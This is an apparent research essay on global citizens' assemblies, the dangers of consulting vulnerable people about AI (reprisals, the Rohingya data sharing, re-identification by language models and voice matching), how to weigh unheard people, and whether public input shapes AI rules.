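The members' main product was a People's Declaration. Organisers presented an interim version on 1 November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The UN secretary-general endorsed the assembly, Scotland's first minister spoke at the launch, and organisers appeared at five events in the area reserved for accredited delegates.

Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly affected climate policy. No government had asked for it or promised to respond to it, and its declaration was still a draft when the climate talks began. The declaration's statements were also very general, partly because the question given to members was general. Members supported making ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, a crime, but spent little time on how such a law would work.

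The organisers had not expected much more. Two of them, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), said the aim was to build citizen power independent of institutions, and conceded that the effect on COP26 was probably limited. Members seem to have hoped for more, and one from Western Asia concluded that world leaders had not listened to people before and would not start now.

### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

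Some of the same people organised a second assembly, which met online from 17 January to 14 March 2026. Its 105 members, from more than 60 countries and territories, considered what changes, if any, people should make to how they produce and consume food so that nobody goes hungry while the world tackles climate change.

The new rules dealt with several earlier faults. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the location lottery had to include at least 60 countries and gave slightly more weight to places vulnerable to climate change. Each host was to find five to ten candidates, which gave the second lottery a larger pool. The words "if any" left members free to say that nothing should change. The assembly also had government backing as part of Brazil's effort to give citizens a role in the UN climate talks. The partners listed in Global Citizens' Assembly's *A global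 network driving citizen-led governance* include organizations from India, Morocco and the Philippines, though one foundation, Iswe, still convenes them.

Members still met by video, and hosts still recruited them, supported them and helped with translation. A larger pool of candidates does not help if the host knows all of them. Members had 42 hours instead of 68 to cover a subject that ranged from farm subsidies to diets.

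Rich Wilson of Iswe reports in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) that the 105 citizens agreed on 22 calls to action, with at least 85% supporting each one. One call is for at least three quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice instead of volume. Another is to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. Support for that position shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, including among people from livestock communities.

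Wilson takes this as proof that people find common ground when they have time and evidence. He may be right, though members who deferred to experts or wanted to be polite would have produced the same numbers. But the call on subsidies is more specific than most of the 2021 declaration, and members spent longer on it than on any other call, which suggests that they did argue.

The methodology and outputs report listed in Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* is the organisers' own account of how the assembly worked. An outside evaluation would need to find out how well members had known their hosts, how many members had never been to school, and whether anyone voted for a call they privately opposed.

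### What a lottery over places does for each group

About 74% of the world's people live under autocracies, so a fair lottery for 100 places should give them around 74. No summit of governments gives them a comparable share. China alone had 18 members in the 2021 assembly. But a place in the assembly does not make it safe to speak. Facilitators recorded the sessions, and the host who sat beside a member needed to stay on good terms with the authorities. In some countries, organisers had to take legal advice because official approval for such online activities takes at least a year. An assembly could collect a Chinese member's honest views about medical advice, but probably not about surveillance.

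People who are offline gain the most. They make up about a quarter of humanity, so they should get around 24 places, which they can use with a host's help. Adults who cannot read should get about 12 places, but organisers would have to replace the booklet with recordings and pictures for them, and set a separate quota for people who never went to school.

A lottery over places has a clear advantage for stateless people because it does not require identity papers. A point can land on a refugee camp as easily as on a suburb. But officially recorded stateless people are only about one in 1,800 of the world's population, so an assembly of 100 has roughly a 5% chance of including one. Population maps also rely largely on censuses, and Myanmar's census left out most of the Rohingya in Rakhine. The 200-kilometre rule weakens the advantage further. A circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square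 kilometres, equal to most of the area of Bangladesh, so a host given a point in the Rohingya camps could recruit a Bangladeshi shopkeeper from another district. Only reserved seats would guarantee that stateless people are included.

Speakers of languages that AI handles poorly will get places in proportion to their numbers, and a local host can usually find someone to interpret. But each speaker will be the only person in their group who could check the interpretation, and often they won't be able to because they don't know English.

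Members had no authority to speak for anyone else, and the facilitation guide states that they represented only themselves. A sample of 100 people is also too small to measure support precisely. If 60 of them support a proposal, support among people like them could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

### Designing a global assembly on AI

A lottery-based global assembly on AI does not appear to have a date or sponsor yet. The closest precedents are online deliberative polls that Meta held with Stanford University. In late 2022, more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality, and in 2023 about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. Meta chose the subjects and was free to ignore the results. The researcher Aviv Ovadya had proposed in 2021 that technology companies hand some contested decisions to assemblies chosen by lottery.

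The simplest option would be to repeat the 2026 format with a question about AI. This would be fairly quick because the network of hosts already exists, but it would have the same problems with interpreting and the same small number of participants.

A second option is to make the assembly larger. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* states a hope of drawing 1,000 points one day. That would cut the margin of error from about ten percentage points to three, but the chance of including a stateless person would still be below 50%. It would also require 1,000 hosts, some 200 discussion groups and $600,000 in payments to members at the 2021 rate.

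A third option is to hold perhaps twenty assemblies of fifty people, each meeting in person and using one language. One could meet in Dagbani in Tamale and another in Rohingya in Cox's Bazar, and each could send two members to a joint meeting. Members would spend most of their time talking without an interpreter, and those who had never used Zoom would be at no disadvantage. The organisers would have to choose the twenty languages, and most members would never meet anyone from another country. For people that governments and online platforms leave out, this still looks like the best of the three options, because it removes the language and technology barriers that hosts could only reduce.

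Whatever the format, the question should be narrower than "How should humanity govern AI?", which would produce another list of principles. Members could discuss what, if anything, an AI system should refuse to tell a teenager, or when a clinic may use one in place of a nurse. They should also be able to add their own question, because a narrow question lets the organisers decide what matters.

Recruiters would need a better test of opinion than whether someone thinks AI is dangerous. They could describe two or three concrete cases, ask what the system should do, and reserve places for people who answer "I have never heard of this." One organization should recruit a member, and another should interpret for her and pay her. Members should hear from experts who disagree with each other, who are easy to find in AI. They should also vote in secret at the start and the end, so that the organizers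 can see opinions that nobody voiced.

The candidates not chosen in the second lottery, of whom there were 575 in 2021, could also serve as a comparison group. Apart from the quotas, only chance separates them from the members, so interviewers could ask both groups the same questions before and after the assembly. If the members' opinions changed and the others' did not, the discussions probably caused the change.

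## What dangers does consultation bring to the people consulted?

A citizens' assembly or survey on AI produces a list of the people who took part and usually a record of what each said. Governments, relatives, employers and armed groups may want to see that record, and the organization that holds it may later use it for another purpose. Taking part can hurt people even when the record stays secret. A question may bring back painful memories, a hoped-for benefit may never come, and the payment may be unfairly low or so high that people feel unable to refuse.

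### Reprisals by governments

Daria Egereva belongs to the Selkup, a small Indigenous people of western Siberia. In late 2025 she went to COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil, as co-chair of the forum that represents Indigenous peoples at UN climate talks. She returned to Russia on 13 December. Four days later, the security service raided at least 17 Indigenous activists in six regions and detained Egereva and her colleague Natalia Leongardt, according to *UN Calls for the Release of Indigenous Rights Defenders* (2026), by the human rights group Memorial.

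Prosecutors charged both women with taking part in a terrorist organization, which carries 10 to 20 years in prison. Investigators allege that the women kept working with Aborigen Forum, a network of Indigenous experts, after the state banned it. Both deny this. They were still in custody in early December 2026, according to *Russia Splits Off Case Against Indigenous Rights Defenders* (Teige, 2026).

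The evidence that Russia was punishing Egereva for her UN work is strong but circumstantial. Ten UN experts wrote to the government in April 2026 that the prosecution may well be a reprisal, and the forum she co-chaired, IIPFCC (2025), calls it illegal retaliation for COP30. During the raids, officers asked activists about their part in international forums, according to the Lemkin Institute's *‘We will not survive’*, a repost of a Guardian article. But the ban on Aborigen Forum dates from 2024, so COP30 may have been only one reason for a case that was already under way. The Russian embassy told the Guardian that the investigation was an internal legal matter. The exact motive may matter little to other activists deciding whether to join a UN consultation, since many of those questioned have left Russia and others will no longer speak up.

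Ordinary people, not only activists, can be punished for answering questions. In July 2022 the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty asked passers-by in Moscow whether Russia and NATO should reduce tensions. Yuri Kokhovets answered by condemning the war in Ukraine and the killing of civilians. According to Political Prisoners. Memorial's *Yuri Kokhovets is a political prisoner*, the security services identified him from the published video and opened a criminal case. RFE/RL, the broadcaster's parent organization, reported that a court sentenced him to five years of compulsory work, and that a higher court changed this to five years in prison in September 2024. He said he would not have answered if he had known that the footage would be published, the Russian outlet The Insider reported.

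The UN secretary-general reports each year on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN on human rights. The 2026 report describes cases from 32 countries in the year to April 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN report warns of reprisals against those who collaborate* (2026). At least 43 people and four organizations suffered reprisals outside their own countries, and some of their relatives also faced intimidation. Consulting exiles instead of people at home is therefore safer, but it still carries risk. The true number of cases is higher because many victims stay silent.

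### Family, employers and armed groups

People who are consulted often have more immediate worries than their government. A woman who tells an interviewer that an AI system should help wives hide savings may have more to fear from her husband. A live-in maid whose employer holds her passport could lose her job, her home and her right to stay in the country for complaining once about the cameras in the kitchen. A promise that the survey team will never share data with the state would do little to protect either woman.

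Armed groups may also punish people for speaking on behalf of a community. Mohib Ullah, a Rohingya leader who had collected testimony about killings in Myanmar, addressed the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva in 2019. Gunmen shot him dead in a camp in Bangladesh in September 2021. The police blamed members of the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, a Rohingya armed group, which denied responsibility. His prominence in the camps probably endangered him more than the speech in Geneva did, but outsiders who pick one refugee to speak for a camp make that person more prominent there.

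### The Rohingya data

In June 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh began a joint registration of Rohingya refugees. They collected family details, places of origin, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. The government gave each refugee over twelve a "Smart Card", which refugees needed for food, health care and other services. Bangladesh also wanted the data because it had agreed to send Myanmar lists of refugees, so that Myanmar could decide whom to let return.

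By early 2021 Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, to the government of Myanmar, which the refugees had fled. Myanmar accepted about 42,000 of them. Human Rights Watch (2021) interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said that UNHCR staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One of the 23 found out on the walk home that somebody had ticked "yes" beside the question about Myanmar on his receipt without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Staff did ask the remaining refugee, but he thought he would not get the card if he refused.

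Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 left their shelters and hid in other camps because they feared being sent back. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings, but it had done so in the 1970s and 1990s.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says that staff asked about Myanmar separately, counselled refugees in their own languages, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature. Families who refused got the same help as everyone else. The agency also had a respectable purpose. Rohingya who wanted to go home one day would need proof that they had lived in Myanmar, and most had no papers.

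The two accounts conflict, and 24 interviews cannot show how often staff skipped the question. Human Rights Watch also connects only 12 of the 21 names to lists based on UNHCR's data. But UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them, and the agency conceded that fuller explanations might have helped in some cases. It also had not carried out the full data protection assessment its own policy required. Even if staff always asked the question, people who had heard nothing about the risks could not give informed consent.

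A survey about AI could go wrong in a similar way. If the team draws its sample from the registration database or asks its questions at the desk that issues the cards, refugees will reasonably assume that their answers affect their rations.

### Distress, false hopes and payment

Questions about AI can touch on painful subjects. A question about face recognition may remind a man of his arrest, and the story about a girl who asks a machine how to avoid pregnancy may remind a woman of her own marriage at fourteen. In *Does It Hurt to Ask?* (2015), Anna Jaffe and colleagues pooled studies of people who had answered questions about trauma. Some were upset at the time, but few regretted taking part. This finding is reassuring about brief distress in people who go home to a safe place, but less so about someone who still lives with the person who hurt her.

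False hopes are probably more common. People who see a foreign team with tablets may expect a clinic, a phone mast or resettlement abroad, and some of them will shape their answers to get it. Others may expect their answers to change a decision, as some members of the 2021 Global Assembly did. Organizers can reduce the disappointment by telling people at the start who will read their answers and what that reader has promised to do, even if the reader has promised nothing.

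Someone who loses a day's earnings to answer a company's questions should be paid for it, and some members of the 2021 assembly were not. High pay becomes a problem when the consultation is dangerous, since a person with hungry children may accept a risk she would otherwise refuse. Paying her less would not remove the danger, so if a fair wage would tempt people into something unsafe, the organizers should make the consultation safer or cancel it. They should also pay her before the first question and let her keep the money if she stops. Such pressure can be strong, and a refugee who believed her Smart Card depended on her consent could hardly refuse.

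### Why removing names may not protect anyone

Suppose a company publishes survey answers without names but with each person's village, sex, age and occupation. If a woman from a village of 1,200 people said that the AI system should help wives hide savings from their husbands, people there might be able to identify her from those details.

| Published details | Villagers who fit |
|---|---|
| Village | 1,200 |
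| Village and sex | 610 |
| Village, sex and age (43) | 6 |
| Village, sex, age and occupation (tailor) | 1 |

Her husband can find her answer without a computer. The company could publish "aged 40 to 49" and "self-employed" instead, which might fit twenty women. But if five of those twenty took part and all gave the same answer, he would still know hers as long as he knew she had taken part.

Even in a large country, people can be identified from records that leave out their names. Latanya Sweeney showed around 2000 that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. People can also reveal who they are by what they say, as when a man mentions that he is the only teacher in his camp who lost a leg.

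### What AI adds

Matching an anonymous interview to a real person used to take a skilled investigator hours. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some identifying details removed, in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and had language models search the web for it. She traced six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

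Li told Anthropic the next day and suggested taking the data down. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told one group of participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. If professionals could misjudge what they were agreeing to, a farmer who has never used the internet is more likely to make the same mistake.

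*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News after the researchers had removed names and links from their profiles. The agent named the wrong person 25 times. These users were easier to find than most people because they had all linked their accounts to their real names before the study. A villager with no online presence is much harder to trace on the web, but a government can search its own records of phones, identity cards and aid recipients.

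AI can also guess who wrote a text from the writing alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of possible authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers that had never been public. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it. The danger is therefore greatest for people who have written a lot online, such as the engineer in Shanghai, and least for people with little or no presence on the web.

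People who cannot read have to answer aloud, and a voice is hard to disguise. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) altered the voices of 4,949 English speakers with two systems, then used software to try to match them to other recordings of the same people. With one utterance from each person, the software seldom succeeded. With five, it matched most speakers correctly in all 55 attempts. The researchers had trained the software on voices altered in the same way, so this is close to the worst case, but an interview contains far more than five utterances. Altering a voice also doesn't remove identifying details from what is said, such as the speaker's name or where she lives, as *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) points out.

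### What the safeguards cost

The simplest protection is to collect less, because nobody can leak or seize an answer that the team never recorded. But a team that does not ask about religion cannot find out whether it missed a religious minority, and one that records only the district cannot compare villages. Audio recordings are also risky to keep, but speakers of the language need them to check the transcripts, so a reasonable compromise is to delete each recording once someone has checked its transcript.

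Asking for consent aloud suits people who cannot read, and it leaves no signed form proving they took part. The interviewer should name the particular risks, ask the person to explain them back, and ask for consent again before sharing the answers with anyone new. UNHCR's guidance already requires this last step. All this takes time, and more people will drop out. The most frightened are likely to leave first, so the results will overstate how contented the population is.

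Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, hides each person's answer behind chance. Suppose a team asks 600 people whether the police should stop using AI to recognize faces. Each person rolls a die where the interviewer cannot see it. Those who roll a 1 say "no" and those who roll a 6 say "yes", whatever they think. Everyone else answers truthfully. If π is the share of people who want the police to stop and λ is the share who say "yes", then

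λ = 1/6 + (4/6)π, so π = (λ − 1/6) ÷ (4/6)

If 250 of the 600 say "yes", λ is 0.417 and π is 0.25 ÷ 0.667, or 37.5%. The margin of error is about 5.9 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The team would need 1,400 people to match the precision of 600 direct answers. List experiments usually require a larger increase in sample size.

The protection is weaker than it looks, because about 188 of the 250 people who said "yes" do want the police to stop. An officer who arrested everyone who said "yes" would be right three times in four. If people were told to answer truthfully only on a 5 or 6, to say "yes" on two of the other faces and "no" on the remaining two, he would be right 55% of the time, but the survey would need about nine and a half times as many people as direct questioning to be equally precise. Frightened people may also say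 "no" whatever they roll. If 60 of the 250 did so, the estimate would fall from 37.5% to 22.5%.

A local review board can spot dangers that a foreign team would miss, such as a meeting place next to a police post. It also adds weeks or months to a project, and in an authoritarian state it may answer to the government and reject any sensitive question. For the Rohingya, a board of refugees and independent lawyers would have been more useful than one that either government appointed. Human Rights Watch wants an independent body to supervise the assessment of data risks before an agency collects any data.

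Aftercare means that someone can help participants who are upset or in danger after the team has left. It needs funding for months after the survey ends. It also conflicts with collecting less personal data, because the team cannot check on people whose contact details it did not keep. The team can instead give participants a number to call, preferably that of an ordinary clinic, because a card with the survey's name on it could reveal that they took part.

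A right to withdraw has a similar drawback, because the team must be able to find a person's answers to delete them. The team can give her a random code and keep no list of who has which, but if she loses the code, she can no longer withdraw. The right also has a time limit. Nobody can recall the 830,000 names from Myanmar, and deleting a text from the web does not remove it from models already trained on it. The team should therefore tell her the last date on which withdrawing will work.

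### When not to consult

Some people argue that protecting people easily becomes an excuse for excluding them. If organizers leave out everyone who might be in danger, they will hear from hardly any dissidents or refugees, and officials will decide without them. A ministry that dislikes criticism can always exclude its critics by saying it is worried about their safety. The commentary on the Jakarta Declaration takes this side.

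The opposing view is that no gain in a company's legitimacy justifies endangering people who cannot leave, such as a refugee without a passport or a wife without an income. An aid worker in Bangladesh told Human Rights Watch that sharing the data with Myanmar should have been "out of the question" until there were minimum guarantees.

It is right to consult people despite the danger when they know the specific risks and still want to speak, can refuse without losing anything, put mainly themselves in danger, and could still affect the decision. An experienced activist like Egereva presumably knew what she was risking in Brazil. If the UN had turned her away for her own good, it would have made a decision that belonged to her.

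Leaving people out of a consultation to protect them is right when the organizers cannot keep the answers from those who would punish the participants, or when the participants cannot really refuse. Both conditions apply to polling Uyghurs in Xinjiang about police surveillance, and their consent would not make it acceptable. Leaving people out is also right when others would suffer the reprisals, or when the organizers could learn the same thing from exiles or existing records. A company that has already made its decision and only wants to say that it asked should not put anyone at risk.

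Many cases fall between these, and it helps to look at what the organizers tried before they gave up on consultation. They may be able to ask about medical advice but not the police, or speak to people who have moved somewhere safer. If they cite danger but have done nothing to reduce it, they are probably making an excuse. Refugee-led groups and exiles from the same community can help judge the risk, though they may also misjudge it because they will not bear it themselves.

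Organizers who decide not to consult a group should normally publish that fact. ISHR's *Human Rights Council reprisals debate highlights growing trend of transnational repression* (2026) notes that the secretary-general's report left out verified cases from four more countries to protect the victims. The report gave the number of countries but not their names, because the names alone could have exposed someone.

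## How should people who were not heard count when a decision is made?

Organizers usually still have to decide when they cannot reach some people or leave them out for their own safety. Suppose a health ministry wants a talking AI system to replace the nurse who first sees patients at rural clinics. Its survey covers 70% of adults, and 60% of those surveyed agree with the plan. The other 30% of adults have no phone, live in a refugee camp or speak a language the interviewers did not use.

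### What 60% support can mean

The people who said yes make up 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of all adults. If everyone in the missing 30% opposes the plan, total support is 42%. If they all favour it, total support is 72%. Writing u for the share of unheard people who agree gives

total support = 0.42 + 0.30u

The ministry can narrow the range only by assuming something about u or by finding out more about it.

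| Assumption about the unheard people | Total support |
|---|---|
| None | 42–72% |
| They are no keener than the people asked | 42–60% |
| Their support is within 20 points of the others' (40–80%) | 54–66% |
| They agree exactly as often as the people asked | 60% |

The economist Charles Manski, who developed this approach to missing data, calls the trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. Results become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Weighting a sample relies on the assumption in the last row holding within each group.

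The plan has majority support if u is above 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 27%, so the ministry doesn't need to know u exactly. If interviewers found 100 of the unheard people at random and 50 agreed, u would probably lie between 40% and 60%, which would put total support between 54% and 60%.

If more than 71.4% of the people asked had agreed, the plan would have had a majority even if everyone who was not asked opposed it. But the people who were not asked may be the ones who depend most on the clinics, so the ministry also needs a rule for how much their possible objections should count.

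### Six ways to decide

The quickest option is to count only the answers received and go ahead. Elections treat people who stay at home this way, but those people had a chance to vote. Doing the same here gives no weight to people who were not heard, and announcing that "60% of people agree" hides this. The ministry could instead require 71.4% agreement among those who answered, which guards against overlooking a majority who disagree. But a high threshold favours the status quo, which in some villages is a clinic with no nurse on most days.

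Estimating the missing answers gives unheard people some weight, but only through opinions that someone else attributes to them. Basing the decision on these estimates is dangerous, because officials who want the plan need only guess that u is above 27%.

Another approach is to ask whether the people the plan would treat worst could accept it. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tests a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and he compares one person's objection with another's instead of adding them up. If the system mishears the language of a mother with a feverish child, she has a stronger objection than a phone owner who wants a shorter queue. Her objection would count just as much if nobody had surveyed her. But officials who have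 never met her must imagine her objection, and they may misjudge who would be worst off. In a village without a nurse, the worst-off person might be someone who would die waiting for one, and who could reasonably prefer an imperfect machine.

A minimum set of rights would benefit unheard people even if they had no votes, because it rules out some outcomes no matter how many people want them. For example, the ministry might guarantee that any patient can see a human in an emergency and that the police never get the recordings.

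But the people who write a minimum standard may exclude others too. When the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, only four African countries were members, and most of the continent was under colonial rule. Some of the drafters were from outside the West, and the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta had "all men" changed to "all human beings". Many former colonies have since ratified treaties based on the declaration, so it has wider support now than it did in 1948.

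Governments still disagree about how central human rights should be to AI rules. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares statements made to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 (a large coalition of developing countries) with China did not mention human rights. Omitting them from a short statement is weak evidence of rejecting them. The chairs' summary also listed respect for human rights as an area of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Such general agreement would not settle specific duties, such as when a clinic must provide a nurse.

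The ministry could also let each district choose. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, recommends combining a global "governance floor" with subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest suitable level should decide. Local choice helps people who are a minority nationally but a majority locally, such as speakers of a language the system handles badly. It does little for women in a district where men run the council, or for refugees whom the council does not count as residents. Some choices cannot be made locally, such as which text a developer uses to train a shared model.

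Finally, the ministry could approve the system for one year, with permission lapsing unless renewed. People who were not heard would get a second chance to speak, and by then they would know how the system works in practice. But renewal could become automatic. Britain's income tax, for example, has officially been temporary since 1842, and Parliament renews it every year. A review is also worthless if the nurses have left or the ministry surveys the same 70%. The ministry should therefore keep the nurses employed during the trial, state in advance what evidence would end it, and set aside money to reach the other 30%.

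The best approach for the clinics seems to be for the ministry to guarantee a human in emergencies, start in districts that want the system, and set an end date. The more harm a mistake would do, and the harder it would be to reverse, the less the survey result should count.

### Standing to object

Standing to object is the right to challenge a decision before a body that must answer, whether or not anyone consulted you. The philosopher Philip Pettit made this kind of challenge central to his theory of democracy in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that a government avoids arbitrary power over people more by letting them contest what it does than by getting their consent.

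For people whom consultations miss, being able to complain may matter more than being invited to speak. An organizer who issues invitations has to predict who will be affected, and often gets it wrong. Someone who complains already knows how the decision affected her, and she chooses the subject. She also doesn't need to be typical. If a clinic's system sent her child home with pneumonia, her case deserves an answer even if 95% of patients are satisfied.

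Since 1993, people who believe a World Bank-funded project has harmed them have been able to ask the Bank's Inspection Panel to investigate, provided at least two of them make the request. Communities in western Uganda complained to the panel about a road project, reporting that construction workers had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015. The panel cannot order compensation, and the cancellation did not undo the harm, but villagers who had no say in the project's design got the attention of its funder.

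Technology companies usually restrict complaints to customers. Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, can overrule the company on individual posts, but its founding rules required people to have an active account to appeal. That requirement excludes people who are offline, even if a post puts them in danger. Under the guidelines for multinational companies from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, anyone with a legitimate interest can complain to a government contact point, without being a customer or a citizen. Rohingya refugees complained about Facebook this way in 2021. The contact points mostly offer mediation and cannot force a company to take part.

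People harmed by an AI system often have no clear way to challenge its decision, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which calls for deadlines and a named party who must respond. OECD's *What can governments do* recommends that governments using AI in public consultations give people ways to seek redress and offer in-person or low-tech alternatives to those who need them.

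A patient should be able to make a spoken complaint at the clinic, in her own language and without an identity card. A relative or a refugee group should be able to complain for her if she agrees. The body hearing the complaint should be independent of the ministry, keep her name secret, reply by a fixed date and have the power to suspend the system while it investigates.

Complaints usually come after the harm, and the person who was harmed has to do the work of making them. Someone who fears the authorities or does not know that a machine made the decision will not complain. If the camp sends no complaints, the body should visit before concluding that people there are content.

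### Does public advice change AI rules?

Government consultations have a poor record. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined calls for comment on AI in three countries in 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Colombia's ministry allowed about a week for comments and published its final plan six days after the deadline. The ministry told the researchers that it had included relevant suggestions, but they found no list of revisions and no change in the plan's structure or content.

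Aaronson and Moreno judged none of the three governments responsive, which seems a little harsh on Australia. Its government published an account of what people had said and linked their concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group. But experts and organizations wrote many of the submissions, so even a responsive government would have learned little from them about people who are offline.

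For the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India added ways to take part by setting up working groups, accrediting outside events and admitting the general public. But Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, found little connection between those discussions and the decisions. Civil society groups could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and executives. More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, which has no mechanism for tracking whether they keep their voluntary commitments. Hickok and colleagues' organizations held a side event at the summit and want a larger role for civil society groups, but the declaration lacks a tracking mechanism regardless of their views.

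The UN Global Dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The range of contributors was much wider than in most AI consultations, but to take part, people still had to know about the process and usually had to write.

Any effect of the submissions is harder to find. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The four themes in Geneva began with opportunities and capacity-building, followed by safety and human rights. Organizers may not have meant this as a ranking, but the order is closer to the governments' priorities than to any other group's. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue, but the General Assembly had already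 arranged that.

The chairs published an 18-page summary in September, and their successors are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Aneja and Gupta say it is still unclear how much the suggestions will be used, and that the Dialogue cannot enforce anything.

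An AI company can change its own rules much faster. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a report on an exercise in which about 1,000 people from several countries ranked answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its systems should behave. The rankings mostly matched, and where they differed, staff considered changing the document.

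OpenAI recorded whether it adopted each proposed change. It adopted several clarifications but held off on allowing erotica for consenting adults and political messages tailored to particular groups. This record is good evidence that public input altered a written rule, but weaker evidence that the rule now reflects humanity's views, because OpenAI chose the questions, worked mainly in English and recruited people who were online. Participants also had no way to appeal when the company rejected a proposal.

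*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) counts an earlier exercise by Anthropic among the promising first steps towards democratic control of AI. About 1,000 Americans helped to draft principles for a model in 2023, and in 2024 the company added one of these principles, on disability rights, to the set it used for Claude 3. One Project's *How to Make AI* claims more broadly that public assemblies have shaped guidelines at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a claim is much easier to assess when the company publishes the proposals beside its decisions, as OpenAI did.

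### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track is a plan to connect public discussions around the world to the UN Dialogue and the AI summits. Tim Davies of the British group Connected by Data wrote its July 2026 white paper with three co-authors, including Rich Wilson, whose foundation convened the 2026 assembly on food and climate. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* asks those who run international meetings to create "docking points", where they would have to hear and consider the results of public discussions. These could include a chance to influence the agenda beforehand and a slot in the main programme. The Track's organizers also want someone to track what happened to the public's advice and report back.

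*Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026) draws on more than 80 consultations on AI, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. Those figures show that many people are willing to take part, but not how often anyone acted on what they said.

The plan is still at an early stage. Its launch was an official side event at the Dialogue, and at the end of July it had no dedicated budget, though its organizers hoped for hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue (Connected by Data, *tim weeknotes*, 2026). The name may also be a problem. According to Connected by Data, some participants at a planning workshop objected that "citizen" can exclude immigrants and refugees. An assembly that recruited from a list of citizens would exclude them in practice.

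### Legitimacy without power

Critics say that consultation lets institutions look democratic while they keep every decision for themselves. The planner Sherry Arnstein made this argument in 1969 with a ladder of eight levels of participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She used the word "tokenism" for informing and consulting people who had no power to make anyone act on their views. *To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, applies the ladder to AI. It cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, most of which consulted people only on narrow details. After launch, control typically returned to the developer, which could then justify whatever it did next by saying it had consulted the community.

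Tech Policy Press's *Beyond the Facade* calls this "participation-washing". Much of the public seems to share the suspicion. Fewer than one in three people in the OECD's 2024 trust survey thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*.

The organizers of the Citizens' Track accept much of this. They reply that people need a permanent connection to decision-makers, which the docking points are meant to provide, and that communities should also audit AI systems. They argue that wide participation makes it harder for companies to capture the process. Their best example is a 2025 exercise for England's education ministry in which teachers held classroom discussions with more than 1,000 students over six weeks. Davies reports that the government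 changed its standards for AI in schools because students were concerned about keeping their relationships with teachers. His organization worked on the project, so an outside account would be more convincing.

The education ministry and OpenAI each asked for advice on a rule they controlled, and both were free to ignore it. The organizers are therefore right that consultation can improve a rule, but it is different from sharing power, as the critics say. A decision-maker could bring the two closer by promising in advance to publish each recommendation with its decision and reasons, and by letting people who took no part challenge the result.

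A New York University team and its partners in Malawi are building a voice-based system for reporting crises, in which community councils are meant to oversee data, updates and deployment after launch. *To be truly participative* describes this as an early experiment and says that the travel, translation and payments cost more than AI budgets usually allow. If a council refused an update and the developers complied, that would be strong evidence of shared power.
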